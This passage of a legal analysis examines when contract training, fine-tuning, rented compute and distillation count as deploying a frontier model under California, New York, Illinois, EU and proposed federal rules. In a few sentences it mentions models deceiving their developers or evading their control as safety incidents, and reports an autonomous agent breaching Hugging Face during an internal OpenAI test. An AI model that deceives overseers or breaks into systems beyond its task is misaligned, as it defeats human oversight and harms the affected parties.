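# When AI development services count as releasing a frontier model

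## How outside firms help build a frontier model, and why release matters

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence model at or near the limit of what developers can currently build. The US state laws on these models define them as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The companies that build them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are often called labs. Labs buy a good deal of outside help, and some also sell help to companies that want their own model. A development service is work or infrastructure that one firm sells so that another can build or change a model.

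Several laws impose duties on a company when it supplies a model to others. Depending on the law, this is called deploying, placing on the market or exporting, but the everyday word is release. Legislators wrote these rules with a lab in mind that finishes a model and then opens it to customers. But development services can give another company a model, or access to one, long before the public sees it, and the laws seldom make clear whether that counts as a release.

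### How a frontier model is made

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, its weights, with values close to random. In pre-training, the developer runs general text and other data through the model, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Software repeats this until the predictions stop improving or the budget runs out. California's frontier law, SB 53, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

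A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in a training run as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this rule, training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, which is just over the threshold of 10^26. One chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 8,000 years for this, and 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months. A company that does not own that many chips has to rent them, and renting them out is the largest opportunity for outside firms.

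All that work produces a file. At two bytes per weight, the example model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, train it further or copy it again, and the original builder has no reliable way to recall it. So where the weights are matters more in what follows than almost any other fact about a development service.

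Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's existing weights. Labs do it to turn a raw predictor into a usable assistant, and their customers do it to fit a model to a specialised field. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, divide customer fine-tuning into two steps, cleaning the specialised data and then retraining the general model on it. Their example of the first step is CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers. A team of lawyers, domain experts and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions for it. Retraining needs far less computing power than pre-training, so it is within reach of firms that could never pay to train a model from scratch. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training at the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

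Evaluation means testing what the model can do and what harm it could cause. Labs test their own models and bring in outside evaluators, who need access to the model and often get it before customers do. Under SB 53, the largest developers must disclose how much these evaluators were involved.

Hosting comes last. The developer, or a cloud company on its behalf, loads the weights onto servers and runs the model there. Users send requests and receive outputs through an interface, without access to the weights themselves.

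An outside firm can help at any of these stages. A compute provider, which rents out computing power, may supply the machines for pre-training and hosting. A lab may sell fine-tuning of its own model as a service. In contract training, one firm (the contractor) trains a model for another (the client) and may carry out every stage up to delivery.

### What depends on release

Under the state frontier laws, deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under the EU AI Act, placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. Under US rules, exporting means sending an item such as software or technology out of the country or, in some circumstances, disclosing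 technology to a foreign national in the United States.

A transaction can meet one of these tests and not the others. A US lab that copies its weights to its own data centre in Singapore has exported them, even though no third party has received anything. A lab that opens its model only to customers in the United States has deployed it without placing it on the EU market.

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to post a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the developer's website, and a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer, defined as one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year,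 must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. These requirements add little work for a lab that was about to announce its model anyway, but they could be a serious problem for a contractor whose client wants the model's existence kept secret. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, but they have to describe and justify the redactions.

Every frontier developer must produce the basic report, whatever its revenue, but the penalties apply to fewer developers. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the California attorney general can sue large frontier developers over a missing document, for up to $1 million per violation. The New York clause has the same limit and allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education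 (RAISE) Act*. A small training contractor that crossed the computing threshold would therefore have to produce a report but would not face that particular penalty.

Release brings more obligations in the EU. The company that counts as the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is among the largest, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

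The US government can require a licence before export, and in 2026 it used this power on models as well as chips. In June, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls in full at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The episode is weak evidence of what export rules require in general, because the government never tested its reading in a final ruling. It does suggest that a company can't assume export law is irrelevant just because its model weights stay in the United States.

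Some duties apply with or without a release. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months by default. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, a large frontier developer will need a current disclosure statement on file before it develops a frontier model in the state. So if a service does not count as a release, the developer does not owe a transparency report for it, but these other duties still apply.

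### Which laws are in force

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in effect | First signed December 2025; rewritten version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in effect | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
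| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill only | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | In force, in stages | In force since 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 |

Of the three state acts, only California's is already binding. It became Chapter 138 of the 2025 statutes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) lists the transparency report among the obligations that have applied since January 2026.

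Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 with a memorandum that criticised the text for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, S 8828, repealed the original article and replaced it with one that closely follows California's act. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) dates the governor's signature on the final version to 27 March 2026 and the opening of the state's registration portal to 10 November. The new article defines "deploy" in the same words as California's act, so an argument about whether a service counts as deployment in one state should carry over to the other. The two acts differ in scope, however. New York's covers only models developed, deployed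 or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York universities.

Illinois has a similar law with one large addition, independent audits of compliance, according to the three-state comparison in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The Illinois law takes effect at the same time as New York's.

The FRONTIER Act could displace much of this, but its prospects are poor in its present form. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports Trahan's office as saying that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports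 that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill still pending then lapses and must be reintroduced.

The federal discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, before the bill, limited the term "frontier developer" to companies with more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. This threshold matters particularly to small contractors, since the state laws have no such minimum.

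### Four cases

Four cases illustrate the question. In each, the finished model exceeds 10^26 operations and the companies are unrelated to one another. The cases differ mainly in who ends up holding the weights and who has title to them. Title means ownership of the rights in the weights, as distinct from having a copy or a licence to use them.

Case 1 is rented compute. A lab chooses the data, writes the training code and runs it on a compute provider's machines. During training, the weights sit in the provider's memory and storage. The provider sells machine time and gets no right to use the model. When training ends, the lab moves the weights elsewhere or pays the provider to keep hosting them. The lab might be seen as releasing the model to the provider, whose machines hold the weights, or the provider might be seen as releasing it to the lab, which could not have built it without the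 provider. Governments already treat this trade as sensitive. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centres, according to Lau and colleagues.

Case 2 is fine-tuning through an interface. A customer wants a lab's model to perform better in its own field, and the lab wants to keep the weights to itself. Qian and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the customer uploads its cleaned data to the lab's servers and the lab runs the extra training there for a fee that typically depends on the volume of data. The lab then hosts the modified model and charges a second fee for use. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and the information company Thomson Reuters have both fine-tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data in this way, and both sell the resulting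 assistants to attorneys. The customer pays for a model made for its benefit but cannot copy it, inspect it or move it to another host. The customer may also offer the model to thousands of its own users, which raises the question of who is releasing it.

Case 3 is contract training with a full handover. The client specifies what the model should do, pays for the work and may supply data. The contractor designs the training run, carries it out and tests the result. It then delivers the weights, assigns all rights in them to the client and deletes its own copies, so it can no longer run or change the model. This case describes a type of contract rather than a particular deal, and companies have long commissioned ordinary software on similar terms. The handover looks like a supply because a complete set of weights passes from one company to another, but the client ordered the training and so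 may have been the model's developer all along.

Case 4 has the same facts except that the contractor keeps a copy of the model or a licence to it. A contractor might keep a copy purely as a backup, with no permission to use it. A licence grants permission, but how much depends on its terms. One contractor may be allowed only to repair the client's model, while another may run it for its own customers or use it as the starting point for the next client's order. A contractor with both a copy and a broad licence can supply the model to new users years after delivery, whether or not the original handover was a release.

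## Making a model available to a third party, and the exception for development

Whether a development service triggers California's transparency report requirement depends largely on the definition of "deploy". In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a company deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy, or combine with other software. Under the development exception, access does not count as deployment if its "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model.

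The California act defines twelve terms, but not "make available", "third party" or "primary purpose". Anyone applying these terms to a particular service has to rely on their ordinary meaning and the rest of the act, and a court could interpret them differently.

### Making a model available

Making something available to someone ordinarily means enabling them to use it. A lab that hosts its model and lets customers send it requests has made the model available for use, even if it doesn't give them the weights.

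The federal FRONTIER bill offers some support for counting hosted access as deployment. The bill text published by Representative Lori Trahan's office gives releasing a model's weights as one example of a significant change in how a company deploys it. A company could only make that change if it had already deployed the model without releasing the weights, which in practice means through a hosted interface. The bill has not been enacted and has no authority over California's act, but its definition of "deploy" is nearly the same.

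Any one of the four purposes is enough. A customer who sends prompts through an interface is using the model. A customer who connects it to a legal database is combining it with other software, and one who has the lab fine-tune it is arguably modifying it. Only copying requires the weights, so the fine-tuning customer in Case 2 can have the other three kinds of access without holding them.

The definition sets no minimum number of recipients and does not depend on payment or publicity, so a single client bound by a confidentiality agreement can be the third party. This is broader than the everyday sense of release. The bill's history gives a contractor only weak grounds for arguing that the definition requires a public launch. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (July 2025) summarised the duty as a transparency report "for each released model", but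 that is a phrase in a synopsis, and the same analysis sets out the definition with "a third party" in the singular.

A customer who receives only answers from a model run by the lab's own staff has no access to the model, and neither has a client who watches a demonstration. A lab also has not made its weights available to a thief who copies them. The state laws deal with theft separately, as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury.

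A lab's own use of its model is also outside the definition. The laws require a large developer's safety framework to cover decisions to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company, and listing both would be redundant if internal use already counted as deployment. Under the version of New York's act that first passed, published by the New York State Senate, a developer deployed a model by using it or by making it "foreseeably available" to others. The word "foreseeably" might have covered a lab that carelessly left its weights where outsiders were likely to find them. The 2026 amendment removed both that word and the developer's own use from the definition.

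### Who is a third party

A third party is presumably anyone other than the company that gives access to the model. A lab's employees are not third parties, since the lab acts through them, while an unrelated customer clearly is. It is less clear whether a client that orders a model counts as a third party. The definition of a frontier developer includes whoever initiated the training, which may cover the client, and it would be odd to call a developer a third party to its own model.

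It is also unclear whether a lab deploys a model when it gives it to another company in the same corporate group. California's legislators defined "affiliate" and used the term to add up a group's revenue, but they did not exempt affiliates from the definition of "deploy". One inference is that they omitted the exemption on purpose, so giving a model to a sister company counts as deploying it. A court might instead treat the group as one developer, particularly in New York and Illinois, where a "person" can be a group of persons acting in concert.

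The same argument works poorly for a contractor and its client, even though they also work together under an agreement. Every supplier has an agreement with its customers, so if a contract were enough to make two companies one person, hardly any customer would be a third party.

### Why access for development is exempt

The exception for evaluators follows from the timing of the transparency report. The report is due by deployment, and a large developer's report must cover the involvement of outside evaluators. If giving evaluators access counted as deployment, the report would be due before the testing it has to describe.

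According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required a developer to disclose the time and extent of "predeployment access" it gave the outside assessors it hired, and any limits it put on their work. That version already contained the development exception in its final form, except that it applied to foundation models in general. Since the legislators wrote about access before deployment, they must have assumed that some outsiders could have the model without its being deployed.

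The case for exempting development is similar, though it rests more on inference. Labs hire outside engineers to work on unfinished models and outside workers to rate the models' answers for use in further training. Without an exception, a lab would have to report publicly on an unfinished model. Governor Gavin Newsom had also vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, which would have imposed duties before training began. The Future of Privacy Forum lists those pre-training requirements among the provisions that legislators dropped, leaving an act that concentrates on deployment. Defining ordinary development work as deployment would have brought back some of what they had removed.

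Neither reason extends to a customer who receives a finished model in order to use it.

### How the wording differs between laws

| Text | What counts as deploying | What access is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Making a frontier model available to a third party for any of the four purposes | Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model |
| New York, Assembly bill as introduced | Using the model, or making it foreseeably available to others | Access reasonably necessary to train, develop or evaluate the model, evaluate other frontier models, or comply with the law |
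| New York, as first passed | Using the model, or making it foreseeably available to others | Access for training, developing or evaluating the model |
| New York, as amended in 2026 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315, engrossed text | Same as California | Access mainly for researching, developing or evaluating the model |
| FRONTIER bill, as introduced | Same as California, but in interstate or foreign commerce | Same as California |

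The New York drafts show two other ways to write the exception. The Assembly bill as introduced required access to be "reasonably necessary" for the exempt activity. A lab that gave outsiders more access than the work required could have failed that test, even if its interest in development was sincere. The version that first passed exempted access "for" training or developing the model, and did not require that access for those purposes be necessary.

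The definition mattered more in those drafts because the original New York act prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the current state laws, deployment mainly triggers disclosure. New York has since adopted California's definition, as IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, confirms. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* suggests that the closer alignment could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states.

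The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also exempts access for "researching" the model, a word that California's exception lacks. The engrossed text predates the act that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the word survived, it would help a university group that wants to understand how a model works without improving it or scoring its performance. In California, the group would have to argue that its research is a form of evaluation. The word would not help a chemist who uses the model to look for new drugs, because the chemist is researching drugs, not the model.

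Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized", which is fair for the definition of "deploy". The FRONTIER bill also follows California closely, but it exempts making "such model" available to "such third party" for the listed purposes, which ties the exception to a particular recipient. A lab that gave its model to ten evaluators and one ordinary customer would have deployed it to the customer, whatever its reasons for giving it to the evaluators. The state laws probably work the same way, since they refer to "a third party" throughout. The federal wording could still change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Representative Trahan had issued a new summary of the bill without its full text. The sponsors' earlier summary, the Office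 of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), sets out the duty to publish a report but does not explain "deploy" or the exception.

### When a purpose is primary

Access often serves both development and use. Suppose a lab runs a paid early-access programme that lets selected companies use a new model in their daily work some weeks before the public launch. The lab adjusts the model in response to their complaints, so the companies are helping to develop the model while also being customers.

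On a broad reading of "primary purpose", the exception would cover this programme. "Primary" can mean fundamental or important, and improving the model is an important aim of the programme even if earning revenue is another. Legislators could have written "sole purpose" but did not, so they must have accepted some mixing of purposes. A strict rule might also discourage labs from trying a model out this way before launch, and companies that use a model for real work find faults they would miss in a staged test.

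On a narrower reading, development or evaluation has to be the main purpose. This fits the text better, because the word "primary" would add very little if a serious interest in development were enough. Nearly all commercial access also produces complaints and usage records that a lab can use to improve its model, so on the broad reading, a lab could open a model to millions of paying users, label it a test version and postpone the report indefinitely.

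The practical argument for the broad reading is also weaker than it looks, because the narrower reading doesn't prohibit or delay early access. It requires the lab to publish its report by the day access begins. The choice of "primary" over "sole" still has an effect under the narrower reading, because a test doesn't become a deployment if the evaluator also finds the model useful for its own office work.

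New York changed its wording from access "for" development to access for the "primary purpose" of development, which is weak evidence for the same reading. The state replaced the whole article with one modelled on California's, so the new phrase may not reflect a separate decision about mixed purposes.

The purpose that counts is that of the company giving access, because grammatically the purpose belongs to the act of making the model available. A customer's joining an early-access programme only to get ahead of its competitors would not alone defeat the exception. The terms of the programme are better evidence of the lab's purpose than the lab's own description, which can't settle the matter because every lab would then write a qualifying purpose into its contracts.

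A lab might give twenty companies free access to a model for six weeks. The companies must file regular fault reports and may not use the model in anything they sell, and the lab's engineers change the model between rounds. This is development or evaluation on either reading. If the same companies instead pay the normal price and build the model into their products, with an optional feedback form, it is deployment, even if the lab reads every form. A discounted programme that permits commercial use but requires fault reports lies between the two. On the narrower reading it is probably also deployment, because most of what the companies receive and pay for is use of the model. These are inferences from the wording, and a regulator might give more weight to whether the lab was still changing the model.

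The purpose of access can change while the access continues. If a customer keeps using the model after the test has ended and the feedback has stopped, the reason for the exemption no longer applies. It is safest for the lab to assume that it deploys the model at that point and that its report is due by then.

### Weights on rented servers

In Case 1, a lab places its weights on a compute provider's machines for training. This is more naturally seen as the provider making its computers available to the lab than as the lab making its model available to the provider. The provider's hardware stores, copies and changes the weights millions of times during the run, and these operations appear to meet several of the four purposes. But the hardware performs them on the lab's instructions and for the lab's benefit, and the provider has no right to run the model for itself.

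If a court disagreed on that point, the exception would still protect the lab during training, because the lab gives the provider the weights in order to develop the model. There may also be no frontier model to deploy for most of the training run.

Hosting after training is a harder case, because the lab has finished developing the model by then. Whether hosting counts as deployment hardly matters if the lab serves outside customers, since it has deployed the model to them and owes the report anyway. It matters if the lab rents servers to run the model only for its own staff. Even then, the lab has probably not deployed the model. Otherwise the same internal use would count as deployment for a lab that rents its servers but not for one that owns them. New York's rule on disclosure statements also lists developing, deploying and operating a model as separate activities, which suggests that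 running a model on a server is not enough to deploy it. But if the lab permits the provider to offer the model to the provider's own customers, the lab has made the model available to the provider for use.

### Evaluators and red-teamers

Red-teamers are testers who try to make a model behave dangerously so that the developer can fix or at least measure the problem. Giving them access is the clearest example of the exception, whether they use an interface or receive the weights. The exception still applies if the developer pays them for the test.

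"Evaluating" covers more than safety testing, since a company deciding whether to buy a model also evaluates it. A short trial on sample tasks seems to fit the wording, although the exception is meant more for testing that informs the developer or the public. A year-long trial inside the buyer's business would be hard to describe as mainly an evaluation.

The exception covers only evaluation of the model that the lab has made available. An evaluator who uses that model to grade another frontier model's answers is evaluating the other model. New York's Assembly bill would also have exempted evaluating "other frontier models". None of the current state laws has those words, so a lab that lends out an unreleased model as a grader is probably deploying it.

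Under the state laws, a developer must report a critical safety incident that occurs while an evaluator has the model, even if giving the evaluator access is exempt. A model deceiving its developer is one type of critical safety incident, but it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

Another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a much wider exemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in red-teaming or other structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill arguably would not have covered that breach, because it began during an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model.

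### An unfinished model shown to a client

During contract training, the client will probably want to see progress. The contractor can let the client try a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved partway through training.

Giving a third party a checkpoint during training often cannot count as deployment, because the checkpoint is not yet a frontier model. The definition covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The example model from the previous section, with one trillion weights and 17 trillion training tokens, passes that threshold only after about 16.7 trillion tokens, or 98% of the run. A model that will take 5 × 10^26 operations passes it after a fifth of the run. The contractor may already be a frontier developer before then, since that definition includes a person who intends to use enough computing power, but the duty to publish applies to deploying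 a frontier model. The July 2025 version of SB 53 was stricter because it applied "deploy" to foundation models in general, so sharing a checkpoint well below the threshold could have counted as deployment by a large developer.

Once the checkpoint qualifies as a frontier model, the client's reason for having it matters. If the client tries it on sample tasks and asks for changes, it is evaluating the model and helping to develop it. If the client installs the checkpoint in a product while training continues, it is using the model, even if the contractor calls it unfinished.

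### Delivery to a client who will sell the model

At the end of Case 3, the contractor hands over the complete weights and the client prepares to sell access to the model. The client can now run the model, train it further, copy it and build it into other software, so the model is available for all four purposes. The contractor has therefore deployed a frontier model, unless the client counts as the developer rather than a third party.

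The exception depends on why the contractor makes the model available, not on the purpose of the whole contract. Delivery may be the last step of a development contract, but the contractor delivers the model for whatever the client will do next. If the client intends to sell the model, delivery is for use rather than development. It makes no difference whether the contractor deletes its copies or keeps one, as in Case 4.

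The answer could differ in two cases. In the first, the parties agree that the client will test the weights for a period before accepting them. Access during that period is mainly for evaluation, so deployment plausibly happens on acceptance, and the contractor could wait until then to publish. In the second, the contractor delivers a raw pre-trained model that the client will turn into a finished assistant. If the client will spend months on that work before anyone uses the model, the primary purpose of delivery is still development, so the contractor can rely on the exception even though it has handed over the weights and will have no say in what the client does next.

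The same distinction applies, on a smaller scale, to fine-tuning in Case 2. The customer's access serves development in some sense while its data is changing the weights. But the customer is paying for a model to use afterwards, and the lab hosts the result for that purpose, so the exception is a poor fit for the service as a whole. Whether the lab owes a new report depends on whether the result is a substantially modified version of a model it has already released.

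### Using one model to build another

A customer may want access to a frontier model to train a different one. The usual method is to have the first model answer many questions and then train the second on the answers. Engineers call this distillation if the second model is smaller and ends up with similar abilities.

The customer is developing a different model from the one it can access. The state laws exempt developing or evaluating "the frontier model", and the FRONTIER bill uses the phrase "such model". Both phrases refer to the model that the lab has made available. If a customer uses model A to train model B, it is using A rather than developing it, so the lab has deployed A to the customer.

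The New York drafts make it less likely that legislators there meant to protect AI development in general and simply didn't think of this case. The Assembly bill used the phrase "other frontier models" to reach beyond the model at hand, but only for evaluation. Even that broader exception didn't cover access to one model for training another.

This matters most for models that the lab has not released. If A is already on sale, the lab should have published its report, and selling A to another customer requires no new one. If A exists only inside the lab, giving a client direct access to it to train B would trigger a report on A. The lab can avoid this by running A itself and delivering only the answers or the finished B, since the client then never has access to A. Delivering B may still count as deploying B if it is over the threshold.

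The Assembly bill for New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, counted a model distilled from a qualifying frontier model as a frontier model too, even if its own training took far fewer than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version leaves distilled models out of that definition. If a contractor distils a large model into a small one and delivers only the small one, that model will usually fall below the threshold, in which case the contractor has not deployed a frontier model.

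## Contract training under US law: who the developer is and what ownership changes

In Case 3, the contractor deploys the model by delivering it to the client, unless the client counts as a developer rather than a third party. Current state laws define a frontier developer by its role in training the model, regardless of who owns the model. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also had an ownership rule, under which a buyer of all the rights to a model could take over the seller's duties.

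### Training a model and initiating its training

In the California text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. The person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to exceed 10^26 operations. New York's amended act has the same definition.

The contractor has trained the model because it designs the run, prepares the data, starts the software and decides what to do when something goes wrong. The definition makes no exception for someone who trains a model for another company or on rented machines.

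If "initiate" has its ordinary meaning of causing something to begin, the client has initiated the training, because the run would not have happened without its order and money. But legislators may have meant the word to settle when a company becomes a developer rather than which company does. The definition pairs completed acts ("has trained", "has used") with unfinished ones ("initiated", "intends to use"). On this reading, "initiated" makes a lab a frontier developer when a run starts instead of months later when it ends. An earlier print of the original RAISE bill, also published by the New York State Senate, handled the same problem with a separate rule requiring anyone who "sets out to train" a sufficiently expensive model to write a safety protocol before training it.

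The question of timing probably explains why the word is there, but that doesn't exclude the client. Someone has to start the training run, and a client that approves the design and tells the contractor to begin has arguably initiated it together with the contractor. A client that only signed an order is harder to call an initiator.

The computing power requirement also treats clients differently depending on what they order. Suppose one client orders a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and approves the budget. It intends to use that much computing power, even though the contractor will operate the machines. Another client's contract says only that the model must pass certain accounting exams, and leaves the method to the contractor. This client may never learn how large the run was, so it is hard to say that it intended to exceed the threshold. A regulator could argue after the run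 that this client "has used" the computing power by paying for it, but that would be a stretch, because ordering a product is not the same as using the equipment that makes it.

The requirement causes a different problem if the two companies divide the training. A contractor might use 9 × 10^25 operations and hand over an unfinished model, which the client then trains with another 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model, but neither company has used that much computing power itself. A court could attribute the whole amount to the client, because the definition of a frontier model adds later training to the original run. In New York, it could also treat the two companies as a single "person" acting in concert. That is easier to argue here than for an ordinary sale, because the companies are carrying out one training plan together.

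### One developer or two

The practical argument for treating the contractor as the only developer is that it knows what data went into the model and how the model performed in tests, while the client may lack the staff to assess a catastrophic risk. The wording of both state acts adds weak support. They refer to a model that evades the control of "its frontier developer", as if each model had only one, but both states' general rules of interpretation allow a singular word to include the plural.

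The argument for treating only the client as the developer is that hiring help doesn't normally make the helper a developer. A lab that brings in an engineering firm for six months is still the developer of its own model, and contract training could be the same arrangement on a larger scale. The client also decides the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions, which make up much of the basic transparency report. After a full handover, the contractor can't fix the model or observe how people use it, though it has still trained a frontier model in the ordinary sense of the words. The argument for the client alone is strongest if the client's own staff direct the run day to day and the contractor mostly supplies labour.

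The text fits a reading in which both the contractor and the client are developers better than one in which only one of them is. The word "or" gives two ways to qualify, and nothing in the definition makes them exclusive. This reading also prevents a large company from avoiding developer status by ordering its models from a small one. The contractor is therefore a frontier developer in nearly every case, and the client is probably one too if it chose or approved a training run of that size.

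When a model has two developers, some duties apply to both. In New York, a frontier developer will have to report a critical safety incident involving "one or more of its frontier models" within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it happened. "Its" could mean every model the company trained or only those it still has. If it means every model the company trained, a contractor that has deleted its copies must still report an incident it learns about years later. The burden would be light, because a contractor with no access to the model will seldom learn of an incident before the client does.

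If the client is a developer, the better view is that delivery in Case 3 is not a deployment, because the model stays among the companies that developed it. The client must publish a transparency report when it makes the model available to its own customers, but not if it only uses the model internally. The contractor has deployed the model if the client neither trained it nor initiated the training, such as when a company buys a finished model that the contractor built on its own initiative. If that delivery counted as internal, nobody would ever have to report, even if the buyer sold access to millions of people.

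A cautious contractor would still publish a report by the delivery date, because a court might hold that any separate company, even a fellow developer, is a third party. A client that wants secrecy can reduce the risk by stating the planned computing power in the contract and recording its own decision to begin the run. Both steps make it easier to show that the client initiated the training.

### When a client or contractor is large

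The heavier duties apply only to large developers, and each law measures size differently. In the following table, the state revenue test and both federal tests include the developer's affiliates.

| Text | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| New York, as first passed | No test | Over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models |
| California, and New York as amended | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | No test |
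| FRONTIER bill, large developer | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion on AI development in the same period |
| FRONTIER bill, very large developer | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion on AI development in the same period |

A contract can fall between these tests. Training a model at the threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and costs about $139 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. Suppose the client is a start-up that has raised $1 billion from investors but has $20 million in annual revenue, and the contractor has $300 million in revenue, including its fee for this order.

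Under the California test, neither company is a large developer, because money from investors is not revenue. Neither therefore has to publish a safety framework or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Either may still have to publish the basic report on deployment, but would not face the penalty for failing to do so. Under New York's original test, the contractor would have been the only large developer, because it spent more than $100 million on compute. New York has since replaced that spending test with a revenue test, which the contractor does not meet. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that this change narrowed the group with additional obligations.

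If the contractor charged $180 million for each order of this kind, three orders in one year would bring in $540 million and make it a large frontier developer for the following year. Its safety framework would then have to apply to its frontier models, including those it trained for small clients. A newly founded contractor that earned $600 million in its first calendar year wouldn't become large until its second, because the test uses only the previous year's revenue.

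A large corporate group can't avoid the state test by placing the order through a small subsidiary, because the state laws add up the revenue of all companies under common control, whether that control is direct or indirect. The FRONTIER bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), is less clear. It defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled through one, or is under common control through one. Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. That looks like a drafting mistake, but it would let a wealthy parent order a model through a new subsidiary with no revenue.

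The bill's spending test counts amounts that a company has "paid or incurred" for AI development. A client's payments to a contractor for training would count towards the client's total, and the contractor's payments for compute would count towards its own, so the same work can help put both companies in the large tier. In the example above, even the client passes the revenue threshold, since $20 million a year comes to about $60 million over 36 months. But if this order is most of their AI work, both companies are well below $1 billion in spending, so neither is in the large tier. They would avoid the bill's annual independent compliance audit and its requirement to publish a safety framework. The $50 million minimum applied to every frontier developer in the sponsors' June draft, but it applies only to the large tier in the July bill.

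New York's original test also had a gap. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) defined a large developer as a person that "has trained" a frontier model and had spent the required amount on compute. If a client hired a contractor to train a model but paid the compute provider directly, the contractor did not meet the spending condition and the client may not have met the training condition. A court could have closed the gap by holding that the client trained the model through the contractor. But the act required "the person doing the training" to assess the compute cost, which suggests that legislators expected the same company to train the model and pay for the compute.

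That gap would have had greater consequences under the original act, which imposed its main duties only on large developers. It required them to write and publish a safety protocol, keep detailed test records and put safeguards in place before deployment. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### The transfer clause in New York's original act

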